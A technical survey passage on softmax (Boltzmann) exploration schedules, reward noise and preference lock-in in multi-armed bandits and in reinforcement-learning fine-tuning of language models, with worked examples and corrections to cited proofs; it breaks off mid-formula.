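# Exploration schedules under noisy rewards: does increasingly sharp selection lock in early preferences during fine-tuning?

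## Selection sharpness, reward noise and what locking in means

A trial-and-error learner chooses among options, sees how each choice scores, and uses the scores to guide later choices. Most such procedures try options fairly evenly at first and rely more on the scores as they accumulate. That is sensible when the scores are reliable, but when they are noisy, increasing reliance on them might let early accidents determine where the learner ends up. Whether this happens is an old question in reinforcement learning. It now matters for language models too, because developers fine-tune them (train them further after the initial training on text) by sampling answers, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

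### Bandits and Boltzmann selection

The simplest setting for the question is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of a fixed set of options, or arms, and sees a noisy reward for that arm only. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) analyses the standard version, in which every arm has a fixed mean reward and the environment draws each reward independently of the past. Regret is the total expected reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. If an arm's mean is Δ below the best arm's, each pull of it adds Δ to the regret. Linear regret means that the learner keeps losing reward at a constant rate. A good algorithm's regret grows more and more slowly, ideally like the logarithm of the number of rounds.

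Boltzmann selection, or softmax selection, is a common way to choose. The learner keeps a running average of the rewards from each arm and picks arm i with probability proportional to

exp(b_t × average reward of arm i).

The factor b_t is the inverse temperature in round t. At 0 the choice is uniform, and at infinity the top average always wins. It measures selection sharpness: how strongly a higher score raises an option's chance of being chosen. (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call it a learning rate, a name that elsewhere belongs to the step size of an update.)

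If a learner knows exactly that two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, it favors the better arm by 2.7 to 1 at b = 10 and by 148 to 1 at b = 50. Compared with always choosing the better arm, holding b at 10 loses about 27 points of reward per thousand rounds, and holding it at 50 loses less than one. These losses continue for as long as b stays fixed, so b_t has to keep rising.

Now suppose the better arm starts badly and its average stands at 0.4. The odds are the same as before, but they now favor the worse arm. At b = 10 the learner still pulls the better arm in about 27 rounds out of 100, so its average soon recovers. At b = 50 the learner pulls it about once in 150 rounds, and even less often if b keeps rising. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a b_t that rises too fast from the start can leave the learner on the worse arm permanently.

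### How fine-tuning uses rewards

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model's policy is the resulting distribution over whole answers to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods treat fine-tuning as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, a complete answer is the arm, and the reward arrives at the end. There are vastly more arms than in an ordinary bandit problem, but the feedback has the same form.

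In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Under the usual formula, a one-point difference predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then samples answers from the model being trained, called the policy, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, normally the model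 as it was before this stage.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For example, a unit test runs the code, or a program compares the final number with the known solution, and the answer gets 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) writes this advantage as the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant). If two answers out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

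Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The model draws n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. On average, the chosen answer's score falls a fraction n/(n + 1) of the way up the model's own score distribution, which is the 80th percentile for n = 4 and above the 98th for n = 64. A larger n selects more sharply, but Liu and colleagues warn that it also makes it easier to find an answer that exploits a mistake in the reward model.

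### Sharpness rises without a schedule

Neither RLHF nor RLVR needs anyone to set a b_t, and yet sharpness rises in both. The cleanest derivation starts from a result in Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Give a softmax policy π one logit θ(a) for each option a, and suppose that the exact reward r(a) of every option is available at every step. The natural policy gradient is an update that measures distance by how much the probabilities change, and with step size η it takes a very simple form here:

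θ_{t+1}(a) = θ_t(a) + η·r(a).

After t steps each logit has grown by ηt·r(a). Taking exponentials,

π_t(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(ηt·r(a)).

This is Boltzmann selection applied on top of the starting policy, with b = ηt. If the starting policy gives both arms equal probability and the step size is 0.1, the odds in the two-armed example reach 2.7 to 1 after 100 steps and 148 to 1 after 500. The more general formula in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) implies that when the step size varies, b is the sum of the step sizes so far. A decaying learning rate therefore slows the rise in sharpness but cannot reverse it.

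In real training, nobody knows the exact reward of every possible answer, so the update uses samples. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the change from a single sampled token with probability p and advantage A: its own logit rises by ηA(1 − p), and the logit of every other token v falls by ηA·p_v. Which logits rise therefore depends on which token was sampled. Mei and colleagues show that the sampled natural gradient can settle on a worse option even when the rewards have no noise. So b = ηt is best read as a baseline, the sharpening that would occur with perfect information.

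The KL penalty puts a ceiling on it. With a penalty, training maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers and is zero when the two distributions coincide. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here 1/β is equivalent to b, so a β of 0.1 corresponds to b = 10 and a β of 0.02 to b = 50. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR have the same objective except for the source of the reward, and algorithms like PPO and GRPO approximate it.

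Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, connect the two formulas. They follow the natural gradient with the penalty included, in the limit of very small steps, and find

b(t) = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β,

where t is now training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With β = 0.02, b is about 9 at time 10 and 32 at time 50, and it creeps towards 50 after that. Early in training the penalty hardly matters and b simply tracks t. Set β to zero, as Lochab and colleagues do in their experiments, and the ceiling disappears.

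Some developers also periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if each round runs to its optimum, the policy after k rounds is the one that a coefficient of β/k would have given, so b rises to k/β even though β does not change. In the paper's experiments, this equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β.

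Several settings get mixed up in discussions of all this, partly because two of them go by the name "temperature".

| Setting | What it controls | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | How far one update moves the logits | Adds η per exact step |
| Number of updates t | How long training runs | b = ηt if there is no penalty |
| KL coefficient β | The cost of leaving the reference model | Caps b at 1/β |
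| n in best-of-n | How many answers compete for one pick | None on the weights; sharpens the choice at the time of use |
| Sampling temperature | How evenly the model draws from the policy it already has | None directly |

Lowering the sampling temperature favours answers that are already probable, whatever their reward. It affects learning only by changing which answers are scored. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with six RLVR methods, all at a sampling temperature of 1.0, and the spread of the policies still changed in very different ways. With noisy rewards, the step size and the number of updates are not interchangeable, even though 100 steps of 0.5 and 500 steps of 0.1 both give b = 50 in the formula, because the longer run takes five times as many readings of each reward.

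### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Fresh noise is error that is new at every trial. Suppose that at each step we observe a noisy reward for both arms of the example, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.5. After 100 steps, the true gap has contributed 10η to the difference between the logits, and the errors have contributed roughly 7η in a random direction. After 500 steps, these contributions are 50η and roughly 16η. The true gap's contribution grows faster than the noise, even though b rises throughout.

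A fixed reward error repeats for the same kind of answer. If a reward model overrates the second option by 0.2, it scores it 0.7 instead of the true 0.5, and the policy moves towards the worse option as fast as it should have moved away. More updates make this worse. Liu and colleagues write a reward model's error as a function ε(x, y) of the prompt x and the answer y, so scoring the same answer again returns the same error. A checker that rejects correct answers in an unusual format produces a fixed error, while a flaky unit test produces fresh noise. An annotator's slip starts as fresh noise, but once developers have fitted a reward model to it, any trace it leaves stays fixed for the whole run.

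Fresh noise would be fairly harmless if the learner kept sampling every option. But in a bandit, an arm yields data only when it is chosen, so an unlucky early average persists for as long as sharp selection keeps the learner away from that arm. This is the first route to error lock-in, which means settling on a worse option because of early noise or misjudgement. A fixed error can also cause lock-in, even without bad luck.

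In preference lock-in, several options are equally good and the learner settles on one because it had a head start. Exact natural-gradient steps do not cause this, because equal rewards add equal amounts to the logits. Two correct answers that start at 60 to 40 stay at 60 to 40 relative to each other, however large b gets. The KL-penalised optimum also preserves the ratio, but sampling does not. Lochab and colleagues point out that the RLVR objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads itself over all of them. In GRPO, a correct answer that comes up more often in the sample is reinforced more in total, so it comes up more often still. In a small simulated task with three correct outputs and no reward noise, they started the policy from a uniform distribution and it collapsed onto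 an arbitrary one of the three.

Unlike error lock-in, preference lock-in doesn't reduce reward on the prompt where it happens. It tends to show up in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@64 is about 73%. If training on other prompts then eliminates the only method that works on this problem, both fall to zero, which is a drop of 2 percentage points for pass@1 and about 73 for pass@64.

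### Why falling entropy proves neither

Researchers usually watch for lock-in through policy entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For whole answers it is −Σ π(y) log π(y), but training logs usually report the average entropy of the next-token distribution along the sampled answers. Both tend to fall when a policy concentrates, but a fall alone doesn't show that the policy has locked in early preferences. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) comes close to treating low entropy as lock-in, describing it as premature convergence to suboptimal behaviour, though it also warns against entropy that is too high.

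A fall in entropy doesn't show whether training has removed errors or locked in a preference. In a hypothetical case, a policy gives correct answers half the time, spread evenly over four answers, and wrong answers the other half, spread evenly over a hundred. Its entropy is about 3.7 (in natural logarithms). If training removes all the wrong answers and keeps the four correct ones equally likely, entropy falls to 1.4 and nothing worth keeping is lost. If the policy ends on one correct answer, which is preference lock-in, entropy falls to 0, the same value it would have if the policy ended on one wrong answer.

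Sharper selection also doesn't always lower entropy. In the two-armed example, if the policy starts at 10 to 1 in favour of the worse arm, raising b evens out the odds until b reaches 23, and raising it further narrows the policy. For natural-gradient updates, *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the general rule that entropy falls when the already likely answers have high advantage and rises when the unlikely ones do. High entropy is not necessarily a good sign either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that a model can keep token entropy high by randomising among plausible next words that lead to invalid reasoning.

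In a run by Yu and colleagues, GTPO, one of their six methods, drove token entropy close to zero early in training. Their smaller model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, taking its most likely answer, still rose from 48.6% to 61.0%, while its pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. The policy became both better and narrower, but the entropy curve alone doesn't reveal how much of each occurred. The researchers trained each model once per method, so the exact figures deserve some caution. To measure the narrowing directly, they grouped correct answers by solution strategy and compared the effective number of strategies before and after training. That number fell in every run with usable results, by between 0.1% and about 16%. Establishing error lock-in requires a different test, with a measure of reward that does not share the training signal's mistakes.

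## Two options and a rising inverse temperature

The case of two arms with fresh noise is simple enough for proofs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use it to show that raising b_t too slowly is also a problem, because the learner keeps pulling an arm that its estimates already show to be worse. No steady rate of growth avoids both this waste and the lock-in caused by raising b_t too fast.

### Rising too slowly

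Suppose first that the learner knows both means. Noise then plays no part, and the chance of pulling the worse arm in round t is

1 / (1 + exp(b_t·Δ)).

For regret to grow only logarithmically, this chance must fall about as fast as 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is roughly log T (all logarithms here are natural). Setting exp(b_t·Δ) equal to t gives b_t = log(t)/Δ. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a slightly finer version, with log(tΔ²) in place of log t. If b_t becomes negligible compared with log(tΔ²)/Δ as t grows, regret grows faster than log(T)/Δ.

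Dividing by Δ matters a lot. With Δ = 0.1 and b_t = 2 log t, the chance of pulling the worse arm is still 20% in round 1,000 and 6% in round one million. About 73,000 of the first million pulls go to the worse arm, which loses 7,300 points of reward. With b_t = 10 log t, which equals log(t)/Δ here, about 13 pulls go to the worse arm. If Δ is 0.01, the 2 log t schedule sends more than 430,000 of the first million pulls to the worse arm, though each one loses only 0.01 points.

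None of this loss comes from mistaken estimates. The learner knows which arm is better and still doesn't choose it often enough.

### Rising too fast

Now the learner has to estimate the means. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' example, a safe arm always pays 1/2. The better arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and 0 otherwise, where Δ is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. Suppose that every pull of the better arm so far has paid 0. Its average is then 0 against the safe arm's 1/2, and the learner picks it in round t with probability

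1 / (1 + exp(b_t/2)), which is less than exp(−b_t/2).

Until the learner pulls the arm again, this chance depends only on b_t, and it falls as b_t rises. The proof that this can produce linear regret has four steps:

1. Pick some round t₀. By then the learner has pulled the better arm at most t₀ times, so all of those pulls failed with probability at least (1/2 − Δ)^t₀. This may be tiny, but it doesn't depend on T. (The paper starts the two averages at 0 and 1/2, which takes care of an arm that the learner has not yet tried.)
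2. After such a start, the probability that the learner ever returns to the better arm is at most the sum of the chances in the separate rounds, that is, the sum of exp(−b_t/2) over all t > t₀.
3. If b_t is at least c log t, each term is at most t^(−c/2). For c > 2 the sum is finite, and the integral of x^(−c/2) from t₀ to infinity bounds it by t₀^(−(c/2−1)) / (c/2 − 1). A large enough t₀ brings this below 1/2.
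4. So with probability at least ½(1/2 − Δ)^t₀, the learner pulls only the safe arm after round t₀ and loses Δ in every round. Expected regret is at least ½Δ(1/2 − Δ)^t₀ · (T − t₀), which is linear in T.

Step 3 of the paper mistakenly multiplies by c/2 − 1 instead of dividing by it. The conclusion still holds, because for each c above 2 some t₀ works, but the constant changes. For c = 3, t₀ has to be at least 16, whereas the printed formula gives 1.

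The theorem also covers slightly more schedules than its proof does. It includes every schedule with b_t > 2 log t, but the proof needs b_t ≥ c log t for some c above 2. With b_t = 2 log t + 1, for example, the chance of a retry is about 0.6/t, so the sum is infinite and step 3 fails. A different example fixes this. Let the safe arm give a reward of 0.9 and the better arm give 1 with probability 0.95. After a failure the apparent gap is 0.9, so b_t > 2 log t makes the chance of a retry less than t^(−1.8), and the sum is finite. By the same reasoning, any c above 1 can lock a learner onto the worse arm in some two-armed problem with rewards between 0 and 1.

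The bound in step 4 is usually far below the true probability of lock-in. In the original example with b_t = 4 log t, suppose the learner starts with the correct value for the safe arm, tries the better arm in round 1 and gets no reward. Its chance of trying the better arm again is 1/(1 + t²) in round t, or 20% in round 2, 10% in round 3 and 6% in round 4. The probability that it never does is the product of t²/(1 + t²) over all rounds from 2 on, which equals 2π/sinh π, or about 0.54. If it hasn't tried the better arm again by round 10, the chance that it ever will is about 9%.

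With Δ = 0.1, the first pull fails 40% of the time. So about 22% of the runs that open this way never go back to the better arm, and each loses 100,000 points over a million rounds. Averaged over all runs, the loss is at least 22,000 points, or three times what the 2 log t schedule loses when the means are known.

### Whether the learner ever comes back

The test in step 3 applies well beyond this example. It uses the sum of the chances of trying the neglected arm over all future rounds, assuming the arm stays neglected. The learner may never try the arm again if this sum is finite and no single chance is 1, but will certainly try it again at some point if the sum is infinite.

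The schedule b_t = 2 log t is a borderline case. The chance of a retry in round t is 1/(1 + t), and these chances add up to infinity, but slowly. The probability that the better arm remains untried from round 2 through round n is 2/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, but after 1,000 rounds about one run in 500 still has not retried the better arm.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) had already used the test in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* for learners whose chances in each round depend on everything that happened before. By an extension of the Borel-Cantelli lemma, with probability one, a learner takes an action infinitely often in exactly those runs in which its chances of taking the action add up to infinity. Infinitely many pulls are enough for fresh noise to average out eventually. The test doesn't show how long this takes, which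 is a serious limitation for one of the remedies below.

### Why no steady rate works

Waste and lock-in both depend on b_t multiplied by an apparent gap. To avoid waste, b_t has to be large enough for the true gap Δ to settle the choice, which for b_t = c log t means a c of at least 1/Δ. To rule out lock-in in the safe-arm example, b_t has to be small enough that a mistaken gap of 1/2 does not settle it, which means a c of at most 2. Since Δ is less than 1/2 in this example, 1/Δ is always more than 2, and no c meets both conditions. For Δ = 0.1 the figures are:

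| c, where b_t = c log t | Pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds, if the means are known | Chance of never retrying the better arm after a failure in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 73,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 6,600 | 54% |
| 10 | 13 | 96% |

A smaller true gap makes the conflict worse because it raises the c needed to avoid waste, while an early average can still be off by as much.

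Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that any monotone schedule is suboptimal. The example supports this for schedules that never decrease and don't depend on T. If the retry chances exp(−b_t/2) have a finite sum, lock-in has a positive probability and regret is linear. If the sum is infinite, there are arbitrarily late rounds T at which b_T is at most slightly above 2 log T. Because b_t never decreases, it was no higher in any earlier round, so with Δ = 0.1 the learner has wasted roughly T^0.8 pulls by round T, much more than log T.

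This argument doesn't cover a schedule that depends on T or on the rewards seen so far, one that lowers b_t from time to time, or one that gives each arm its own b. The remedies use all of these kinds of schedule.

"Suboptimal" here also means that regret grows faster than logarithmically, which doesn't always mean linearly. The schedule b_t = log t is very wasteful, as the first row of the table shows, but its regret is not linear. With rewards between 0 and 1, the apparent gap never exceeds 1, so each of K arms keeps a chance of at least 1/(Kt) of being pulled at step t. The learner tries every arm forever, the averages settle, and the share of pulls that go to worse arms tends to zero. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026), which studies the same rule with many near-best arms, therefore overstates the result when it describes it as showing that any shared monotone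 schedule can suffer linear regret in some small problem.

Finally, the result concerns plain averages. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) cites a 1998 proof by Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer that regret is bounded by a power of log T when the temperature falls. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues list that work among the methods that use importance-weighted estimates, which divide each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, so the reward from an unlikely choice counts for much more than it would in a plain average. The 2014 paper used fixed temperatures in its experiments because earlier tests had found no practical benefit in lowering them.

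### Holding b constant, then jumping

The first remedy in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues separates exploration from commitment. The learner holds b_t at 1 for the first 16eK·log(T)/Δ² rounds, where K is the number of arms, and then jumps to log(tΔ²)/Δ. With K = 2, Δ = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, the holding phase lasts about 120,000 rounds. In that phase the learner picks each arm with probability at least 1/(eK), or 18%, so it can expect to pull each one more than 20,000 times, which makes the averages very accurate. The jump then raises b_t from 1 to about 71 and the odds in favour of the better arm to about 1,200 to 1.

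The paper calls this schedule nonmonotone, although b_t never falls. The argument above doesn't apply to it because the holding phase gets longer as T grows. Lock-in now requires the better arm's average to be misleading after the whole phase, which is less likely when the phase is longer. A holding phase of fixed length would make lock-in less likely, but regret would still grow linearly in the long run.

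The paper proves a regret bound of order K·log(T)/Δ² for this schedule. The printed proof loses a factor of 2 in one exponent. Doubling b_t after the jump fixes this without changing the order of the bound.

While b is held at 1, though, the learner splits its pulls almost evenly, so about 57,000 go to the worse arm and it loses 5,700 points. Much of that loss comes from conservative constants. If both arms give rewards of 0 or 1 with probabilities near one half, and their true means differ by 0.1, the averages after 1,000 pulls of each arm would be in the wrong order only about four times in a million.

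The bigger problem is that setting the schedule requires knowing Δ. Suppose the schedule is set for a gap of 0.1 but the true gap is 0.01. At the end of the million rounds, b_t is about 92, so the odds of choosing the better arm are only 2.5 to 1. If the schedule is set for 0.01 to be safe, the formula gives a holding phase of 12 million rounds, longer than the whole run.

### Guaranteeing retries

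Singh and colleagues' schedule from 2000 uses the estimated gap instead. In a bandit problem it sets

b_t = log(t) / (largest estimated gap between any arm and the current leader).

With two arms, this gives the arm that looks worse a 1/(1 + t) chance of being pulled, whatever the averages are. With m arms, the proof gives each arm a chance of at least 1/(mt). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues quote the floor as 1/t, but the missing m doesn't matter for the test. The chances add up to infinity, so the learner never abandons an arm. b_t still goes to infinity, so in the limit the learner picks the arm with the highest average. Setting b_t this way doesn't require knowing Δ or T.

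The drawback is that retries are rare. An arm that keeps looking worse can expect only about 13 of them between round 2 and round one million. If an arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 but fails on its first pull, there is about an 8% chance that its average still hasn't reached 1/2 at any point in 13 retries. In such a run, almost all of the million rounds go to the safe arm. Each further retry tends to take longer to arrive than the last, because each one multiplies the elapsed time by a constant factor on average (on a logarithmic scale). This fits Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' remark that it is easy to construct problems in which the schedule's regret, though sublinear, grows almost as fast as T. A referee of their paper asked whether the older schedule would lose by much at practical problem sizes, but the published experiments don't include that schedule.

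Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, schedule the retries instead of leaving them to chance. Their algorithm runs in blocks. In block i, it first pulls every arm w·i^α times, rounded down, where the user chooses w and α. It then runs K·2^i rounds of Boltzmann selection, with b_t proportional to √t. Selection sharpens much faster than it would with any multiple of log t, but the forced pulls keep correcting the averages.

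With w = α = 1 and two arms, the learner reaches block 18 within a million rounds and makes 171 forced pulls of each arm. If Δ = 0.1, the forced pulls of the worse arm reduce the total reward by only 17 points. The paper proves that regret is of order K·(log T)^(1+α), even though the learner doesn't know Δ or T.

The proof and the experiments give less support than this suggests. For the settings just used, the bound includes a constant of about 10^1335, so it guarantees nothing about any feasible run. In the experiments, which included speeding up the training of classifiers and recommending items in social networks, the algorithm matched or beat its competitors. On several tasks the best settings were w = 0.1 and α = 0.7, but with those values w·i^α rounds down to zero until block 27, which starts only after about 134 million rounds per arm. With the other winning pair, w = 0.2 and α =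 0.5, it rounds down to zero until block 25. If the code followed the printed algorithm, the winning runs contained no forced pulls, and they would be evidence that plain Boltzmann selection with b_t proportional to √t did well on these tasks, which is almost the opposite of the paper's point.

Random retries also help in Q-learning, where a learner estimates the long-run value of each action in each state of a multi-step task. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) analyses Boltzmann selection with an inverse temperature of c log n at step n. Its regret bound after N steps includes a term N^(1 − c·Δ/2), where Δ is now the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one. A larger c would shrink this term, but the proof requires a small c to keep exploration going. If rewards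 are at most 1 and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's, c can be at most 0.0125. With that c and Δ = 0.1, the exponent is 0.9994, so the bound is almost linear in N. This is an upper bound, so actual learners may do much better. If the learner also takes uniformly random actions at a slowly falling rate, the bound improves to about N^0.9 for any Δ.

### Giving each arm its own randomness

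All of these schedules apply the same b_t to an arm with one pull and an arm with ten thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues identify this as the basic flaw: Boltzmann selection takes no account of how uncertain each average is. (Another referee remarked that researchers in reinforcement learning already knew this.)

The paper's main remedy starts from another way to make a softmax choice, in which the learner adds independent random noise Z_i/b_t to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. If the Z_i follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the choice probabilities are the same as in Boltzmann selection. The usual rule therefore scales every arm's noise by the same factor, 1/b_t. Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration instead scales it by s/√N_i, where N_i is the number of times the learner has pulled arm i and s is a constant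 that should match the spread of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper recommends s = 1/2.

In the safe-arm example, the better arm has failed once and its noise has size 1/2. The safe arm's noise shrinks with each pull. Once that noise is negligible, the learner retries the better arm with a probability of about 31% in every round, however late, because only further evidence lowers that probability. It is about 13% after four failures in a row and 0.7% after 25, when a learner would have good reason to give up.

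For two arms, the regret bound is of order σ²·log²(TΔ²/σ²)/Δ, where σ measures the spread of the rewards, and the learner does not need Δ or T as inputs. At Δ = 0.1, T = 10⁶ and σ = 1/2, the full bound is about 2,600 points, less than half the regret from the holding phase. The bound still grows somewhat faster than the regret of UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest average plus a bonus for having few pulls. UCB's regret grows like log(T)/Δ, without the square on the logarithm.

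A second bound, 200σ·√(KT)·log K, holds for any gap. Its dependence on T is the best possible, and the paper shows that the factor log K cannot be removed for this algorithm. However, the constant makes the bound almost useless at this scale. For two arms and a million rounds, it allows a loss of 98,000 points, while pulling the worse arm every time at Δ = 0.1 would lose 100,000.

The learner needs to know roughly how noisy the rewards are. If s is too small, the first bound still holds, but one of its terms grows like exp(σ²/2s²). Compared with s = σ, setting s to half of σ multiplies that exponential by about 4.5, and setting it to a tenth multiplies it by about 3 × 10²¹. For rewards with occasional extreme values, the paper offers a variant that replaces the plain average with a more robust estimate and has a bound of the same form.

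Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also ran a simulation with ten arms over a million rounds, in which nine arms gave a reward of 1 in 50% of pulls and the best arm did so in 51%. They compared their method, Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration, and UCB with Boltzmann selection at a constant b_t and at b_t proportional to log t and √t. With ordinary rewards, some of the Boltzmann versions did reasonably well if the constant suited the problem. When the best arm's first 5,000 rewards were set to zero, all the Boltzmann versions failed to identify it, while Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration and UCB continued to do well. This was a stress test of recovery, so it doesn't show how often such a start would occur.

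Boltzmann-Gumbel exploration has no simple formula for its choice probabilities, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to reuse the logged data to evaluate another method. Bian and Jun (2021), in *Maillard Sampling*, revive a rule from Maillard's 2013 thesis that does have one. It picks arm i with probability proportional to

exp(−N_i·(estimated gap of arm i)² / 2σ²).

Compared with Boltzmann selection, this rule squares the gap and replaces the shared b_t with a factor that grows with the arm's own pulls. After one failure in the safe-arm example, the better arm keeps about a 38% chance of being chosen in every round until the learner pulls it again. Bian and Jun prove that the rule's regret has the best possible leading term as T grows, 2σ²·log(T)/Δ for two arms. At Δ = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, that is about 69 points, plus lower-order terms. They also propose a version that the user can make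 greedier. A very greedy setting may do badly at first, but they prove that it recovers in finite time.

These last two rules depend on each pull drawing new noise. They reduce an arm's randomness as its pulls accumulate because its average reward should then be close to the true value. If the reward has a fixed error, the average settles on the wrong value and the randomness still disappears. The rules also need a count of pulls for every option, which common fine-tuning methods don't keep. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* gives this as its reason for studying the shared schedule, since the sampling temperature in GRPO doesn't depend on how often the model has already tried an answer.

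## Many options, several of them nearly best

In the two-armed examples, lock-in causes high regret because a learner that abandons the better arm has only a worse one left. A language model has far more options, many of which may be about equally good. In *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati (2026) prove that when there are enough good arms, b_t can rise much faster than 2 log t while regret stays low. The learner in their model often abandons good arms, but it usually has others that are nearly as good.

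### A thick upper tail

The model has m arms, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The arms' success rates are independent draws from a prior, a distribution that describes how good arms tend to be. The thick-tail condition requires the share of arms with a success rate within ε of 1 to be proportional to ε for small ε, up to constant factors. A uniform prior satisfies this exactly. With 1,000 arms, about 10 then have success rates above 0.99, and the best has a rate of about 0.999.

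When the tail is thinner, the share is proportional to ε^a for some exponent a above 1. With a = 2, a set of 1,000 arms contains on average 0.1 arms above 0.99. The main theorem covers a = 1.

The learner pulls every arm once and then uses Boltzmann selection on the plain averages, with the same b_t for all arms. The theorem bounds the Bayes regret, which is the regret averaged over both the draw of the arms and the noise.

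### Why an unlucky good arm has substitutes

The proof builds on an earlier proof for the greedy rule, which pulls each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average. The greedy rule is Boltzmann selection with an infinite b_t, so with two arms it is the worst case for lock-in. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the rule does well when there are many good arms.

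For a small threshold δ, an arm is reliable if its success rate is at least 1 − δ and its running average would stay above 1 − 2δ however often the learner pulled it. If at least one arm is reliable, the greedy learner never again pulls an arm whose average has dropped below 1 − 2δ. Bad arms drop below that level quickly, so the learner loses little reward on them, but some good arms drop below it too. An arm with a success rate of 0.99 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in its first ten pulls, and the first failure brings its average down to 0.9 or lower. If δ is below 0.05 and another arm is reliable, the learner never pulls that arm again.

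The outcome depends on whether any arm is reliable. Bayati and colleagues prove that for small δ, an arm with a success rate of at least 1 − δ is reliable with probability at least 0.2. (For a success rate of exactly 1 − δ, the probability is actually about one half.) With 1,000 arms, a uniform prior and δ = 0.0138, about 14 arms have success rates above 1 − δ, and about 10 of those are reliable. The chance that none is reliable is roughly 3 in 100,000. With two arms, usually neither is reliable.

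The resulting regret is of order m or T/m, whichever is larger, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that under the thick-tail condition no algorithm can achieve regret below the order of √T or m, whichever is smaller. So greedy is about as good as possible when m is near √T. If there are more arms than that, the learner can pick √T of them at random and ignore the rest. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) also obtains near-optimal worst-case bounds for greedy with subsampling. With fewer than √T arms, greedy's guarantee gets worse while UCB's stays close to the optimum.

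The 0.2 depends on the rewards being 0 or 1. An arm that succeeds 99.9% of the time hardly ever produces a misleading reward, so noise nearly disappears among the best arms. Gaussian noise of a fixed size doesn't disappear, and the guaranteed probability that a good arm is reliable shrinks with δ. The bound for subsampled greedy then rises from order √T to order T^(2/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000 at T = 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. For general noise with thin tails, the bound is of order T^(3/4).

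In simulations, greedy performed better than these weaker bounds suggest. Bayati and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds with 1,000 arms and a uniform prior, using greedy restricted to a random subset of the arms as a baseline. With rewards of 0 or 1, plain greedy had 3.2 times the regret of this baseline, and UCB had 17.5 times. With Gaussian noise, the ratios were 1.2 and 6.7. In another experiment, which used real data as context for each choice, greedy did much worse with 8 arms than with 300, as the argument predicts.

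### The bound for a rising b_t

Boltzmann selection adds a cost that greedy doesn't have. At any finite b_t, some probability leaks from the top arm to the others, and with 1,000 arms small leaks could add up. Overman and Bayati bound the Bayes regret by a constant times

m + T·δ + m·(1 + log(1/δ)) + (1/δ)·Σ exp(−b_t·δ) + T·exp(−c·m·δ),

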